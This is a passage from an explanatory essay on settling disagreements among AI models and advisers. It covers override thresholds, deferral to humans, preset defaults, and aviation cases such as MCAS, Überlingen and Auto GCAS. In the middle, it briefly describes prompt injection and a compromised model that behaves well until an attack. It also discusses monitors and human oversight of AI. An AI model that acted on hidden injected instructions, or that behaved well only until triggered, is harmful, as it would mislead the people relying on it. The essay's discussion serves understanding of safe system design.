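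He and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to overturn the majority, using signs such as whether the minority had introduced new arguments. It overturned the majority 48 times and was right 39 times, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When they asked GPT-4o to judge the debates instead, most of its reversals were mistakes. The classifier's gain may be somewhat overstated because they chose its cutoffs on small samples.

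The best number of alarms also depends on how readily the models raise them. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 14 language models to judge feedback that other models had written on students' faulty programs. The judges recognised over 96 percent of valid feedback but typically caught less than 25 percent of invalid feedback. When judges are this lenient, even a few objections are significant. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 objected gave an estimate of the share of valid feedback that was within 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. But this rule still caught only 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human-labelled examples to find that four worked best.

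Sometimes one objection is enough to override the majority. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tested four ways of combining the verdicts of AI judges that gave each point in a legal answer a colour label. The most accurate method, which scored 0.852, labelled a point red if any judge did and otherwise followed the majority vote.

### Floods, vetoes and unreliable probabilities

The most familiar complaint about sensitive alarms is that they go off too often. Under the one-alarm rule in the table, only about 1 in 60 alarms is real, and people tend to ignore such a system or switch it off. Uber's one-second braking delay was one response to this problem. Designers can account for it in the expected-cost rule by including lost trust in the cost of a false alarm, which raises the threshold. They then have to predict how users will behave, which is harder than estimating the damage from a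 needless stop.

The rate of false alarms can also vary widely between tasks. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tests a rule that accepts an answer agreed on by a group of language models only if the remaining uncertainty is low enough. On one set of questions, the rule rejected 81.9 percent of wrong agreements but also 31.9 percent of correct ones. On two other sets, it rejected about 90 percent of wrong agreements but also 74.2 and 61.6 percent of correct ones. A designer who tuned the rule on the first set would have expected far fewer false alarms than occurred on the other two.

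An override also gives a lot of power to a model that is broken or under an attacker's control. In a majority vote, the other models can outvote it, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this. It also reports that committees of language-model judges resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The one-alarm rule has no such protection, and averaging offers little in a small ensemble. If one of three models always reports a probability of 1, the average can't fall below 0.33, so the car brakes for everything. Even if the other models correctly report probabilities near zero, the ensemble would need about a dozen members to stop the faulty one from triggering the brakes alone.

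Weighting the models by plausibility helps with the simplest faults, because a model that keeps predicting hazards that never appear loses influence. It doesn't help much against an attacker who makes a model behave well until the attack. Any rule that lets one correct model overrule two others will sometimes let an incorrect one do so.

The threshold also requires the models' probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that a hazard is present in about 60 percent of the cases to which a model assigns a 60 percent probability. Elkan notes that some classifiers give estimates that are much too extreme but still rank cases in the right order. Designers can then test the system on past cases and choose the cutoff that works best, whatever its value.

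Calibration can also fail because hazards were more common in training than they are in use. Elkan gives a correction for this. Suppose half the objects in A's training data were people, but only one in 100 objects on the road is a person. The correction lowers A's estimate from 60 percent to about 1.5 percent, which largely removes the case for braking. It assumes that people and harmless objects each look the same on the road as they did in training.

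Using more models doesn't always help. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares three-model ensembles with their best individual members. On average, the ensembles were less accurate, made more high-risk errors and showed more dangerous overconfidence, with the largest gap in overconfidence. The ensembles used majority votes, so the result doesn't show how averaging the models' probabilities would have performed.

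### Danger on both sides: the Boeing 737 MAX

The override is easiest to defend when a false alarm does little harm, but sometimes heeding the warning and ignoring it are both dangerous. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

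The same can happen on the road. If a truck is following the car closely, a needless emergency stop might have a penalty of 50 instead of 10. The threshold for braking then rises to 50 / 150, or 0.33. The average estimate is 0.22, so the car should continue. A system that uses the highest estimate would still brake, because it guards against hitting the person but not against being hit by the truck. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing the odds of harm if a system acts with the odds of harm if it abstains.

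The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a protective system can create danger by responding to one false warning. The aircraft's large engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, and in some unusual manoeuvres this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allowed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

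Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that false data from a single sensor had activated MCAS. In the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

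MCAS also activated erroneously more than once. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches, but once they released a switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After several activations, the pilots could no longer counter the stabiliser with the elevators alone.

The harms here are the reverse of those in the braking example. A missed activation would leave the controls feeling too light in conditions that the aircraft rarely enters, while a false activation could cause a crash. If a false activation is 100 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 100 / 101, or about 0.99. MCAS should have acted only on very strong evidence, which one unchecked sensor could not provide.

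The redesigned software compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the pilots. If they are closer than that, it uses the middle value of the two readings and its previous result, which reduces the effect of small oscillations. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft with the column alone. With only two sensors, the software can't identify the faulty one, but it doesn't have to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

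The FAA did allow MCAS to rely on a single sensor if the system detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the limit of one activation would restrict the damage.

### Who sets the costs

The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake is expected to do, and people can reasonably disagree about that. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer described the treatment threshold in 1975, but there is still no agreement on the best way to determine it. The threshold varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight individual doctors and patients give to each risk.

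Even a simple table of costs can contain a mistake. Elkan criticises a widely used set of bank-loan data in which refusing a loan costs 1 if the customer would have repaid it and 0 if the customer would have defaulted. The bank has lent nothing in either case, so its cash position is the same and the two costs should be equal. A similar objection applies to the braking example, which gives a cost of 10 to braking hard for a bag and 0 to braking hard for a person, although passengers may be hurt either way. If braking always costs 10, the threshold rises from 0.091 to 0.10. The car still brakes if it uses the average of 0.22, but it no longer brakes if it uses the geometric mean of 0.098.

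The 10-to-1 ratio is also hard to defend as a real policy, because it would let a car drive on when there is a 9 percent chance that a person is in its path. The ratio should probably be far higher. Designers can avoid some of this argument by calculating the ratio at which the decision changes (3.5 above) and debating only the cases near it.

Someone still has to choose the figures, and a manufacturer has an interest in what they are. Boeing assumed pilots could deal with an MCAS malfunction, although most of them did not know the system existed, according to the US House Transportation Committee's preliminary findings (2020). Partly because of this assumption, Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, and the system escaped closer scrutiny. In effect, Boeing had set the figure for the harm from a false activation too low.

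A safer design might also have been more expensive for Boeing. In an interview reproduced in Satcom Guru's *regulations around augmentation systems* (2019), a man named Ludtke discusses a version of MCAS that would use two sensors and shut off if one failed. In his view, it would have required a new cockpit alert and possibly simulator training for pilots, which "was off the table". A regulator is supposed to correct for such incentives, but AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that an international panel concluded the FAA had delegated too much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. Boeing was therefore doing much of the work of judging whether its own cheaper design was safe enough.

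## Asking a person to decide

An override depends on figures for how bad each error would be, which someone chose long before the car met the object in the road. With human arbitration, a person makes that judgement when the models disagree.

The person may know something that none of the models does. A driver may have just seen a child walk behind a parked van, and a nurse may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug that is still on the record. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that such knowledge can let an expert outperform even the best possible classifier for the input it receives. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) also allows for the person having "side information". A fourth model with the same input would still lack this knowledge.

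A person can also make value judgments. When the models agree on the facts but not on how bad each outcome would be, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. A patient choosing a treatment has a better claim to make that decision than the company that trained the model.

The other reason to ask a person is that they can answer for the decision afterward. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gives the example of Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Kalshi's own staff decide what happened, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases, so traders know who is accountable. But this reason holds only if the person has real control. Someone who gets one second to respond to an alarm can be blamed for an outcome they had little influence over.

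### The deferral rule

The person may be no better than the models, and asking takes time and money. Researchers call the problem of deciding when to ask "learning to defer". *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system with a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or hand the case to an expert.

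If all mistakes are equally bad and asking is free, the system should hand over whenever the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, include a cost of asking, c. The system should then ask when

person's chance of being right − c ≥ model's chance of being right.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the decision to ask a person should depend on expected losses rather than the chances of being right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats asking as worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee.

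In the braking example, the average estimate is a 22 percent chance of a person, so the car's best action on its own is to brake, with an expected loss of 7.8. Suppose a human arbiter judges correctly 95 percent of the time, whatever the object is. Following the arbiter has an expected loss of

0.22 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.78 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.49,

so asking is worth up to about 6.3 units.

Comparing accuracy alone can lead to the wrong choice here. An arbiter who is right 75 percent of the time is less accurate than a system that calls the object harmless, which is right 78 percent of the time. But following that arbiter has an expected loss of 7.45, slightly less than the 7.8 from braking, so even this arbiter is worth asking if doing so adds no loss.

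The rule compares the person and the model on the same case, so disagreement among the models doesn't by itself justify asking the person. If three detectors disagree because the road is dark, a remote operator watching the same dark video may do no better. Soen and colleagues' preferred version of the rule favours deferring when a case is uncertain in a way that suits the expert.

The system learns when to ask a person from past cases that record the input, the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "ask" as one more label, alongside "person" and "harmless". Training raises the score of the correct label in every case, but raises the score of "ask" only in cases that the person got right. If "ask" has the highest score in a new case, the system asks the person. Soen and colleagues leave the existing model unchanged and train only the part that decides when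 to ask, which is useful when the model is expensive to retrain.

These records can go out of date because people get tired and recover. Mou and colleagues therefore let the person's chance of being right vary over time, and estimate it from whether recent answers were correct. The system can check only the answers it asked for, so if it stops asking a tired expert, it gets no new evidence that the expert has rested.

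### How a deadline changes the cost of asking

Many versions of the rule assume a fixed penalty for asking a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) drops this assumption for systems with a limited number of experts, because the penalty is higher when other questions are already waiting. With a deadline, the penalty stays nearly constant while an answer can still change the outcome, then jumps once it no longer can.

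The size of the jump depends on what the system does while it waits. If the car keeps driving until the arbiter replies, an answer after 1.6 seconds comes too late to prevent a collision. The expected loss is then 22, the same as for continuing without asking, instead of 1.49. Being late therefore costs about 20.5 units. Let q be the probability that the answer arrives in time. Ignoring any fee, asking is better than braking at once when

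1.49q + 22(1 − q) < 7.8,

or when q is above about 0.69. An arbiter who is right 95 percent of the time is still not worth asking if the answer arrives in time in only two cases out of three. The 1.6 seconds also have to cover noticing the question, looking at the road and pressing a button, which is very little even for a driver who is already watching.

The designers can remove most of this added loss by having the car brake at 1.6 seconds if no answer has arrived. A late reply then leaves the expected loss at 7.8, no worse than if the car had never asked, and the arbiter's speed affects only how often asking helps. So designers can't calculate the expected loss from asking until they decide what the system will do if nobody answers.

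### Agents that ask when their models disagree

A system without records of a person's past answers can ask the person when its models disagree. Kota had three language models answer 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same search results. On 47 percent of the questions, the models all agreed with high confidence, and these answers were right 97.87 percent of the time. Kota proposes sending the other 53 percent to a person. The test can't show how much a person would help, because it used Kalshi's own decisions as the correct answers.

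Two theoretical designs come with proofs about how often they ask a person to decide. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a large collection of world-models, which are theories of how its surroundings respond to its actions. The agent weights the models by plausibility, as Bengio and colleagues weight their theories, and selects them from the most plausible down until their total weight exceeds a set fraction β. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across the selected models.

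Suppose models A, B and C were world-models with weights of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. If β is 0.9, the agent needs to include only B and C, whose weights add up to 0.95. The worst expected loss is 4 from continuing and 9.8 from braking, so the agent continues. If β is 0.97, the agent also has to include A. This raises the worst expected loss from continuing to 60, so the agent brakes.

Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, favoring more plausible ones, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks whenever its worst case is zero reward. The agent asks because its world-models disagree. If they all agreed,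 its best plan would be worth at least as much as the mentor's, and it would have no reason to ask.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking tends to zero, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They give no limit on how long either takes. They also prove that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The proof covers events that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. For each such event, the collection contains a world-model in which all reward stops once the event occurs. While the agent keeps that model, it either avoids the event or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, asks the mentor.

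The other design imitates a person instead of pursuing a reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that has many models of what a human demonstrator would do. It keeps the plausible ones, using the same test that Bengio and colleagues later used for their second bound, in which a smaller α keeps more models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

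If the figures 0.60, 0.04 and 0.02 were three models' estimates of the probability that a driver would brake, the imitator would brake with probability 0.02 and continue with probability 0.40, the lowest estimate for each action. It would ask with the remaining probability of 0.58. Because it asks only when its models disagree, it would never ask if all three estimates were 0.50, even though the driver would be hard to predict. It would choose between the two actions at random, as it predicts the driver would.

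Cohen and colleagues do give a finite bound. If the imitator asks with probability θ at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

n (24/w + 12) / α³,

where n is the number of possible actions and w is the initial weight of the true model of the demonstrator. The imitator can go on asking for ever, but it must ask less and less often. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind, and by step 10,000 it would be down to 1 percent.

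The guarantee is very loose. With two actions, w = 1/3 and α = 0.01, the bound is 168 million, which allows about 1.3 billion steps on which the imitator is at least 50 percent likely to ask. At 25 decisions a second, that is more than a year and a half. In Cohen and colleagues' simulation, the imitator asked far less often than the bound allows. It learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the employee it was copying. Over 32,768 steps it asked about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4 percent of the steps where a client needed a recommendation, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

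The proofs for both agents assume that the truth is among the models they start with. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic in many settings, and they can't offer a general way to choose α, which depends on the unknown weight w.

For a system with a deadline, the most important assumption is that the mentor answers whenever the agent asks. In both designs, the mentor chooses the action for that step before the next step begins, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving while it waits for an answer. The theorems limit how many questions a person will get but don't cover what the agent should do if a question goes unanswered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is closer to practice in one respect, because the available experts can change from one round to the next.

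Cohen and Hutter also allow the mentor to be a policy already known to be safe, instead of a person. A program can answer before the deadline, but it doesn't have the private knowledge or the responsibility that are the reasons to ask a person.

### Deciding, vetoing and setting the rules

Proposals to keep a human in control can give that person very different jobs. In practice, these jobs differ mainly in what happens if the person does not respond.

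| The person's role | In the braking example | If the person does nothing for 1.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Decides each case | The car asks whether to brake | The car has no decision and keeps moving, unless it has a fallback |
| Can veto | The car chooses an action, and the person can reverse it | The car's choice stands |
| Sets the rules beforehand | The person has already fixed the penalties or the fallback | The car follows the rule |

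Only the first role is full human arbitration. A veto takes less of people's time because they act only when they object. For example, UMA, a service that settles prediction-market questions, accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. Kota reports that people dispute only about 1.5 percent of proposals. Disputed proposals go to a vote that takes another 48 to 96 hours.

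A veto also requires a different skill from choosing an action, because the person must spot the danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. Their agent has the mentor choose the action, so the mentor doesn't need that skill.

A person who sets the rules beforehand avoids the deadline and can take months to decide. This keeps human judgement about values and some human responsibility, but the person can't know the details of a particular case, such as the child behind the van.

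### Who demands a human decision

The EU's AI Act has detailed requirements for human oversight that include all of these roles. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which sets out the current text, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Their veto powers must include disregarding or reversing a system's output and halting the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build in some of the oversight measures before sale, which is a way of setting rules beforehand.

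The article requires a human decision in each case only for certain biometric systems, which identify people from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act's preamble, extracted on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the two-person check by the serious consequences of a wrong match.

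The Act's oversight rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the oversight rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 14 sets no response time. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so providers and regulators will have to work out what oversight means for a decision that takes a second.

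Demands for human involvement in military decisions have been broader and vaguer. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports on a CNBC interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

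No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account, in the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. An earlier commitment was firmer but much narrower. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the White House said Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that China's official summary said the same.

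The 2026 wording does not define the human role. An officer who approves each strike is "involved", but so is one who can cancel a strike and, arguably, an official who wrote the rules of engagement a year earlier. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the governments define which decisions must stay with humans.

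## Following a default set in advance

A system that asks a person to decide still needs a default policy, which its designers set beforehand, in case nobody answers. The default can back up another rule or be the system's only rule.

The main advantage of setting a default in advance is that the designers of the car in the example can spend months on a choice the car must make in 1.6 seconds. They can test the policy on thousands of recorded and simulated encounters, correct it, and show it to a regulator before it puts anyone at risk. When the models disagree, the car has almost nothing left to work out.

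A default also lets other people know what will happen. A driver who knows that driverless cars brake when in doubt can leave more room behind them. Nobody outside the car can predict the result of a vote or a calculation of expected harm in the same way, because both depend on estimates that only the car has. However, a default ignores whatever is unusual about the case at hand.

Defaults take three main forms. Designers can rank the advisers, choose a safe state or simpler controller to fall back on, or have the system give no answer.

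### An order of precedence

In the braking example, the simplest ranking is either "always follow model A", which makes the car brake, or "always follow model B", which makes it continue. A ranking like this wastes information, as the section on voting showed. It is much more useful when two parties must act at the same moment and the safety of each depends on what the other does.

Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, TCAS alerts the crew to traffic when that time falls to 48 seconds and recommends a manoeuvre at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The crew should respond within five seconds, without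 asking air traffic control first.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

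| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev crew starts down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advice to climb, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
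| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens and had turned to a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict more than two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. The Zurich controller also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

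Both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing operator had based its manual on FAA guidance, under which crews follow TCAS even when it conflicts with the controller's instructions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control in one place but required pilots to follow TCAS over the controller in another.

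The two crews used different orders of precedence, and either order would probably have prevented this collision if both crews had used it. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed the controller, who had given the Boeing no new instruction, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

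A similar mismatch had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft, a Boeing 747, to descend. Its crew obeyed, although TCAS was advising them to climb. A DC-10 was descending towards the same point on the advice of its own TCAS. The 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, and the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on board.

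#### The rule after Überlingen

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, adopted clearer rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November. The British text is *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA. Pilots must follow the TCAS advice immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advice. Once a pilot reports such advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

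In the wording that ICAO considered, warnings of a stall, of windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or of nearby ground take precedence over TCAS. A crew therefore has a complete ranking, with those warnings first, TCAS next and the controller last.

Either ranking could have worked at Überlingen, but there are good reasons to rank TCAS above the controller. The two TCAS units coordinate their advice directly, while a controller may not know what they recommended. Zurich's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, a third of the time between the first TCAS advice and the collision. TCAS also issues its advice only when normal separation has failed, which is when the controller is most likely to have missed something.

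The rule depends on both crews following it. If one climbs as TCAS advises while the other climbs on a controller's instruction, obeying TCAS may bring the two aircraft together. The ban on manoeuvring opposite to TCAS advice limits this danger. A crew that stays level disrupts the plan much less than one that moves the wrong way, because TCAS can protect an aircraft from another that has no TCAS and makes no avoiding manoeuvre.

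Publishing a rule isn't enough to make it a shared default. Under guidance from August 1997, which ICAO reproduced in a letter in August 2002, pilots were supposed to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. The guidance was almost five years old at the time of the collision, but it had not reached every manual or training course.

Compliance is still poor. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that in radar data covering nine million flight hours in Europe, crews followed only 38 percent of TCAS recommendations. In 58 percent of cases they did not follow the advice or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 percent. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advice, but crews were still flying almost a third of the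 recommendations incorrectly.

FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, accepted that its data could not directly show whether the poor responses had made flying less safe. A crew may, for example, climb too slowly in an encounter that would have ended harmlessly anyway. But the study's figures do undermine the claim that a default lets everyone know what will happen, which is true only if the people who must carry out the default do so. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic alerts, so their crews received no recommendation to follow.

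Engineers have responded by making the system less dependent on pilots following its advice exactly. A 2008 version of TCAS can reverse its advice in more situations where two aircraft are climbing or descending together, as they were at Überlingen. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help the crew fly the recommended manoeuvre or fly it for them.

#### ACAS X

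With ACAS X, the family of systems that succeeds TCAS, even more is decided in advance. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, a computer calculates the best advice for a very large number of possible encounters and stores it in a table, which the onboard system uses in flight.

Each entry covers a particular state, such as the height difference between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time until they pass, and any advice already on display. The designers attach a very high cost to a near-collision, a small cost to giving advice at all, and larger costs to strengthening or reversing it. They also supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. The computer then starts at the moment of closest approach and works backward one second at a time, using the formula

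cost of an action = its immediate cost + average of the lowest costs available one second later.

The average covers every state that might follow, weighted by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving advice now carries a penalty of 1 and leaves a 0.1 percent chance of a near-collision, which carries a penalty of 10,000. The total for advice is 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 11. If the system stays silent, there is a 90 percent chance that the other aircraft turns away, with no penalty, and a 10 percent chance that the situation worsens, with a remaining penalty of 50. The total for silence is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the table will favour silence in that state.

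In flight, the system's exact state is uncertain because its measurements contain errors. The system assigns a probability to each plausible state, uses those probabilities to average the stored costs of each action, and chooses the action with the lowest average. This takes very little time because most of the calculation is already complete.

A default set in advance is a risk-weighted override for which people have already judged how bad each outcome would be and chosen the best actions. The car's designers could build a small table of these defaults. For a 22 percent chance of a person, the entry would be "brake" if nothing is close behind and "continue" if a truck is. Engineers can check every entry before the car leaves the factory, which they can't do for a person's judgement or a language model's free-form reasoning.

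Designers who use a table still have to settle disputes about how bad each outcome would be, but they must do so early. The table's advice also depends on their model of the world. If pilots respond more slowly than the designers assumed, or a type of encounter is missing, the system will still look up its advice quickly, but the advice will be wrong.

### A safe state or a simpler controller

A ranking still requires one of the advisers to be right. The designers may instead choose an outcome that is acceptable whichever adviser is right. For driverless cars, the usual choice is the minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines this as a stable, stopped state that a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

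The word "minimal" allows some risk. A car stopped on the shoulder is usually safer than one stopped in a traffic lane, but even a stopped car can do harm in some circumstances. The definition also describes where the car ends up, not how it gets there. From 20 metres per second, a gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 100 metres. That works if a sensor fails on an open road, but the object in the example is only 60 metres away. By the deadline, only hard braking can stop the car in time.

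#### The Simplex architecture

A system with a fallback needs a way to determine when to switch to it. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, uses a monitor to switch between two controllers: a complex one that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple one whose behaviour engineers can prove safe.

The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over, not whether the complex controller's decisions are good. Engineers first work out which states are recoverable, meaning the simple controller can avoid disaster from them. At each check, the monitor determines whether the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the complex controller does in between. If not, the monitor immediately hands control to the simple controller.

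In the braking example, the complex controller is the ensemble, and the simple controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 28.6 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks 25 times a second, so the car travels 0.8 metres between checks. After 1.56 seconds, the car is 28.8 metres from the object. By the next check it would be 28.0 metres away, too close to stop in time, so the monitor switches to the simple controller now and the car brakes.

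That calculation assumes that the ensemble holds a constant speed. If it could also accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the car would need slightly more room, and the monitor would have to take over one check earlier, at 1.52 seconds. The guarantee holds only for the behaviour and road conditions that the engineers allowed for. If rain reduced the available deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would be 50 metres and the car would have to brake within half a second, so a monitor that still assumed a dry road would take over too late.

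The models can safely keep disagreeing until the monitor takes over. However, even if the system accepts B and C's classification of the object as an empty bag, the monitor still brakes, because its proof covers collisions with any object. The expected loss is then 7.8, the same as for braking at once. The designers could program the monitor to ignore harmless objects, but recognising them would make its safety depend on the same kind of model that caused the disagreement. Simplex is therefore most attractive when the monitor can check the danger with simple measurements, such as distance and speed, and the fallback does little harm.

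#### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter jets is built on much the same idea. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and protects pilots who lose consciousness under high acceleration or don't realise that they are flying toward the ground. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the recovery path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

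The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. They ranked staying out of the way above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment when the plane can still recover. By then, a pilot who is awake and intends to pull up will normally have done so, so the delay removes many false alarms without giving up the chance to recover.

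In May 2016, a trainee F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out, and the pilot survived. By 2019, the system had been credited with saving at least seven F-16 pilots. That count doesn't show how often the system failed or activated needlessly, but it is strong evidence that an automatic default can work when the person who would otherwise have to decide is unconscious.

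Auto GCAS and MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software, both take over part of the flying without the pilot's approval. Auto GCAS steers away from the ground and acts only when a crash is otherwise imminent, while MCAS pushed the nose down and could do so repeatedly because of one bad sensor. The safety of each system depended on which way a mistake would send the aircraft, not simply on whether it acted automatically.

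### Giving no answer

A system that produces text or code may have no safe action to fall back on, but it can often return nothing. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that answers only when enough models could plausibly have given the same answer.

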